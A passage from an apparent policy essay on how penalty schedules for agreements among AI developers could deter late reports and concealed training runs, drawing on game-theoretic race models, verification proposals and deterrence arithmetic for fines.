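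| 20% of turnover, as in the EU's Digital Markets Act for repeat violations | $8 billion | 73 days | $4 billion | $800 million |

The state laws punish other failures, such as concealing a safety incident, so the first two rows show only the scale of the fines that American legislators have chosen. With a 50 percent chance of detection, even the EU fine of $1.2 billion deters only gains worth up to about five and a half days of revenue.

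Nobody has measured what a company would gain by hiding a training run. The gain is small if the report goes to a confidential office and nothing follows, because the company can still carry out the run. It becomes large when a report can lead to an inspection, a delay or a rival learning the company's plans.

Suppose a report triggers safety tests that delay a product by three months, and the product would have added 10 percent to the company's revenue in that quarter. Avoiding the delay is worth $1 billion. If the chance of detection is 50 percent, the total penalty must be at least $2 billion to deter the company from evading the tests. If the fine is the EU's maximum of $1.2 billion, good standing must be worth another $0.8 billion. If the chance of detection is 25 percent, the total rises to $4 billion, or 10 percent of annual turnover. A schedule that works for reporting alone may therefore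 fail once reports restrict what companies do, as Downs and his colleagues warned about treaties.

The investment behind these companies adds to the pressure. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites an estimate by The Information that Anthropic signed agreements for computing capacity worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, much of it in multiyear commitments. A company that owes such sums can't easily accept a long delay, whatever its managers think of the rule.

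### Leaving, and the last round

A signatory can leave the Accord and lose little, so a private schedule could not impose large penalties. A law is harder to escape, because avoiding it means leaving the market. If a quarter of the company's turnover came from the EU, leaving to avoid a $1.2 billion fine would cost it $10 billion a year in revenue. Whether the option to leave undermines a schedule therefore depends mostly on who enforces it and how large their market is.

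The possibility of a last round is more dangerous because it affects laws as well as private agreements. In the four-member game, the threat to end cooperation works only if members value the next round at least half as much as the present one. Suppose a company would normally give next year a weight of 0.9 but sees an even chance that somebody will have won the race by then. Its effective weight is 0.45, which is too low for the threat to deter it. A company that expects to take the lead may also believe that it will be too rich or too important to punish.

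Gan's model shows how the timing of a penalty matters even when the punishment is simple. The only penalty is that the other country restarts its own programme. In his worked example, a country receives 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it secretly advances and nobody finds out in time, and 1.0 if both race. Cheating stops being attractive if the chance of timely detection is at least

(3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1.0) ≈ 32 percent

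That is a modest requirement, but a country that is only just deterred would still get away with cheating 68 percent of the time if it tried. The time available for detection also shrinks. Computing capacity doubles every six months in the model, even during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later catches up faster. The follower needs 12 months to catch up if it starts when the pause begins, 8.6 if it starts after a year and 5.7 if it starts after two. The countries therefore need more and more monitoring, and after about 19 months it costs more than cooperation is worth to them.

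Slow procedures make the agreement end sooner. The agreement can last until month 14.8 if a country takes one month to act after detecting cheating, but only until month 10.9 if it takes two. A penalty schedule that begins with a notice and a month for corrections could use up time that the other parties need.

Gan's dates come from values he chose for illustration, and he says he had no evidence for some of them. In his model, the follower overtakes the paused leader only temporarily, and the leader still reaches the final goal first after it restarts. The warning about delay therefore applies to a race in which even a temporary lead is valuable. Companies may not be in such a race, but the drafters of an agreement can't safely assume they aren't.

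### Slowing down a violator

Several papers directly model how penalties affect a race to develop AI. In the first, *To regulate or not* (2019), teams either follow safety precautions or ignore them. Precautions cost money and time, and the first team to finish wins a large prize. A team that wins by ignoring precautions may suffer a disaster and lose everything it has earned.

Later models in the series use a race of about 100 steps for a prize of 10,000, in which unsafe teams move 1.5 times as fast. The researchers' formulas then give these average payoffs per round to one of two teams:

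| Chance of disaster for a winner that is always unsafe | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 51 | 62 | 122 | 0.6 |
| 60% | 51 | 31 | 61 | 0.6 |
| 90% | 51 | 8 | 15 | 0.6 |

At a 60 percent risk, the teams face the same dilemma as the players in the four-member game. The dilemma exists at risks between about 33 and 78 percent. Above that range, teams that copy successful rivals learn to take the precautions without any penalty. Below it, the two teams together earn more by ignoring the precautions.

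*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models a race in which safe teams can slow down a rival that was unsafe in the previous round. Punishing also slows the punisher, as might happen if a company stopped sharing knowledge with a rival. These penalties reduced unsafe development in the dilemma range, even when they slowed the punisher a lot. In the most extreme case, the penalty stops both teams and neither finishes the race, much as a grim trigger ends cooperation for everyone.

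At low risks, strong penalties that did little harm to the team imposing them suppressed fast development that benefited both teams. Rewards that sped up safe teams avoided this problem but were usually less effective in the dilemma range. Copying the rival's last move, which sustains cooperation in many repeated games, did not help at all, because a team that waits one round to react has already fallen behind in this race.

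The results still held when the researchers assumed that unsafe teams could be caught and would lose all their income for that round. An unsafe team racing a safe one earns about 2 a round from sales and 150 from its chance of the prize, so losing the sales hardly matters. If AI companies see their race in the same way, a penalty that delays the next model will deter them more than a fine based on current turnover.

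Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, added an option for two teams to promise each other at the start that they would be safe. Only a team that broke its promise faced a penalty. A team that refused to promise could develop unsafely without punishment, though teams willing to commit would respond by ignoring precautions too.

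This arrangement avoided much of the harm at low risks and improved safety in the dilemma range. An outside institution that punished broken promises produced similar results. But when slowing a cheater by one step also slowed the punisher by one step, some teams signed and then cheated. These teams largely disappeared when the same penalty slowed the punisher by only 0.3 steps. Han and his colleagues suggested that damaging a violator's public reputation might be a penalty that sets the punisher back little enough to work.

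Neither model tests a graduated schedule, because the loss of speed is the same after a tenth violation as after a first. Both also assume that a disaster hurts only the team that took the risk. They leave out the public's losses, so a policy that looks like over-regulation in these models may be sensible for a technology that could harm outsiders. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by contrast, a catastrophe at any company destroys what every company hoped to win. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) adds that most existing models assume the winner takes all, and that shared safety tests or joint research could make real development less like a race.

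### Finding a hidden run

Any penalty schedule depends on someone detecting the violation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) divides verification into finding the world's AI computing capacity, checking that known capacity isn't running a large training job, and confirming that test results are genuine. A company's missed deadline is visible without these checks, but detecting a training run on unknown capacity requires finding that capacity first.

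Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent ways for states to check one another:

- security features inside AI chips
- devices that read the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things like power use
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence agencies

The last three need little new technology, though nobody knows how well they would work against a determined violator. Baker and colleagues expect that states could evade the first three until researchers solve a list of technical problems.

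Combining imperfect checks greatly improves detection if they fail for different reasons. Three checks that each catch 30 percent of hidden runs would together catch about 66 percent, reducing the penalty needed to deter a violation from 3.3 times the gain to 1.5 times. Better detection is therefore worth more than a larger fine that a company might escape by leaving the agreement.

Building these systems will take time. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman criticises Plan A, a scenario in which the United States and China verify a joint pause covering about 99 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. He points out that, by the project's own assessment, many of the necessary systems don't exist yet, and that the parties would still have to trust the first declarations, the inspectors and the body that settles disputes. An agreement among a few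 companies in one country would need to cover much less, and could start with staff interviews and whistleblower protection.

### Proposals for responding in steps

Some proposals already contain a sequence of responses. Baker and colleagues suggest answering ambiguous findings with requests for clarification, investigations and closer checks, and also consider pauses and partial penalties. They note that the parties can treat a refusal to cooperate with inspectors as a violation, as happens in efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. A company could not then escape a penalty simply by hiding evidence.

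*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would start with diplomacy and economic sanctions and allow states to escalate to other ways of disrupting a dangerous project. Within each country, penalties for forbidden research would be proportionate to the violation and large enough to deter it. Researchers who made a forbidden discovery by accident would have a secure way to report it. A party with credible information about a hidden site could request an inspection, and the host country would have to grant access within 24 hours of the decision to inspect.

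That deadline fits the problem Gan describes, but the treaty's executive council must reach consensus to order an inspection. Under the unanimity rule that van Miltenburg and colleagues tested, 81 percent of penalties lapsed. An inspection is milder than a penalty and might attract more support, but a single council member friendly to the suspect could block it.

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes an arrangement in which each company makes its own contract with the same outside auditor and promises to pause certain work if the auditor reports that a model has failed its tests. Rivals therefore don't have to judge one another, but they would still face antitrust risk unless the government required the pause.

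Many companies' safety policies also contain steps, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls "if-then commitments" because a company promises a particular response if a model reaches a particular level of capability. A model can trigger one even when the company has broken no rule, so these commitments can't replace a schedule of penalties.

### Two violations that need different schedules

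A late or mistaken report and a concealed training run both leave the other parties without information, but they differ in almost every way that matters for a penalty. A late or mistaken report is often an accident, is easy to spot, brings the company little gain, and can be corrected. A company that conceals a run does so deliberately, may gain a great deal, and still has the trained model after it is caught.

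| Step | Late or mistaken report | Suspected concealment of a training run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Notice | Immediate inspection, with no penalty yet |
| 2 | Correction by a fixed date | If inspectors confirm it, a large fine, a halt to work on the model and loss of shared benefits |
| 3 | Independent audit, which the company pays for | For a second concealed run, a ban on training runs above the reporting threshold |
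| 4 | Loss of shared benefits until the reports are in order | |

Graduated penalties for late reports can start with a notice because a company gains little by reporting late. Suppose a company saves $2 million by neglecting its reports and the other parties notice 90 percent of missing ones. A total penalty of about $2.2 million is enough to cancel the expected gain, and an audit at the company's expense could easily cost that much. Correcting the lapse also gives the other parties the reports they wanted. Greece's suspension from emissions trading worked in a similar way.

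*Deliberative Curation* (2026) proposes rules for AI agents that maintain a shared body of knowledge. Offenders move from warnings to restrictions, suspension and finally a ban. Serious violations carry more weight, and the period for counting violations is set so that occasional malfunctions don't lead to heavier penalties. Companies differ from software agents, but they will also make scattered mistakes, especially when they count the computing in a run.

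The same graduated penalties would fail to deter concealment. If hiding a run is worth $1 billion and the other parties detect a quarter of hidden runs, a company that complies after its first notice will hide four runs on average and gain $4 billion, however large the later fines are. A single run may also secure a lead that no later penalty can undo. The first confirmed concealment therefore needs a total penalty of about $4 billion. Part of it should be a delay, since time probably matters more than money to a company in a race.

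The penalty for a first concealed run has to be high, but the schedule can still be graduated. The fine can rise with the size of the run and the length of the concealment, and a second concealed run can bring a heavier penalty.

A company that deliberately hid a training run may claim it made a reporting mistake. A notice requiring a complete report within days helps distinguish the two. A company that made a mistake can easily comply, while one that meant to hide the run must either disclose it or make a second false statement, which is much harder to explain as an error. A company that discloses the run only after the notice should also be penalized for the time it gained, since otherwise it could ignore every deadline until it received a notice. Neither measure helps if nobody suspects that the run exists.

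A large first penalty would also badly hurt an innocent company, so it should rest on two independent checks, such as a whistleblower's account and an inspection of the data centre. The inspection should carry no penalty, because the accusation may be false, and it should begin quickly, because delay may help a real violator.

### Should every penalty be strict?

One could apply the heavy penalty to every missing report. A company with lawyers and accountants doesn't need a mild first penalty to learn that others are watching. In Ambrus and Greiner's experiment, groups with unreliable records did better under severe punishment than under mild punishment, and in Han's models of the dilemma, the strongest penalties were the most effective. A single strict rule would also end arguments about whether a missing report was a mistake.

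A fine of $1.2 billion for every missing report would punish honesty. A company that found it had undercounted a run would pay the full amount if it confessed, but with a 50 percent chance of detection, its expected fine for saying nothing would be only $0.6 billion. Even a company with no wish to deceive would have a reason to keep quiet, and the other parties would lose the reports they most need.

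Officials may also hesitate to impose such a penalty on an important company for a clerical error. *Who Can Say No?* cites Amodei's view that the perceived need to stay ahead of China limits how far democratic countries can slow their own companies. A government that shares this view might refuse to halt its leading developer even for a serious violation, so an automatic fine could be a more credible threat than a long shutdown. This reluctance is a weakness in any plan that starts with severe penalties, and a strict rule for late reports would make it worse by creating more cases in which officials have to back down.

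### Should there be no penalties at all?

The opposite case is that companies are more willing to sign a promise that can't be used against them, and their reports may be franker if lawyers don't have to treat every line as evidence. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls the voluntary White House framework "in many ways a positive step". Small fines could also reduce cooperation. Managers in Tenbrunsel and Messick's studies cooperated less under a weak penalty than under none, and a fine worth 13 minutes of revenue is very weak.

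That is a better argument against token fines than against penalties in general. AI companies have already revised promises that carried no penalty. *Silent Revision* (2026) traces changes in their safety policies and finds that Anthropic softened its pledge to pause well before dropping it in February 2026. The second version of the policy promised instead to "act promptly to reduce interim risk", and the study found no explanation from the company for the change. The chemical industry's experience with Responsible Care, which had no working penalties, was also discouraging.

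Han's work on voluntary commitments gives some support to both sides. Teams could refuse to commit without being punished, and this freedom helped when the risk was low. But the commitments worked because a team that signed and cheated could expect a penalty, and cheats survived when punishing them was too great a burden on the punishers. When a team refused to commit, the others also stopped restraining themselves. Companies could apply the same principle to reporting by sharing their reports, safety tests and research only with companies that also report. A company that stayed out would pay no fine, but it would know less about its rivals than they knew about one another.
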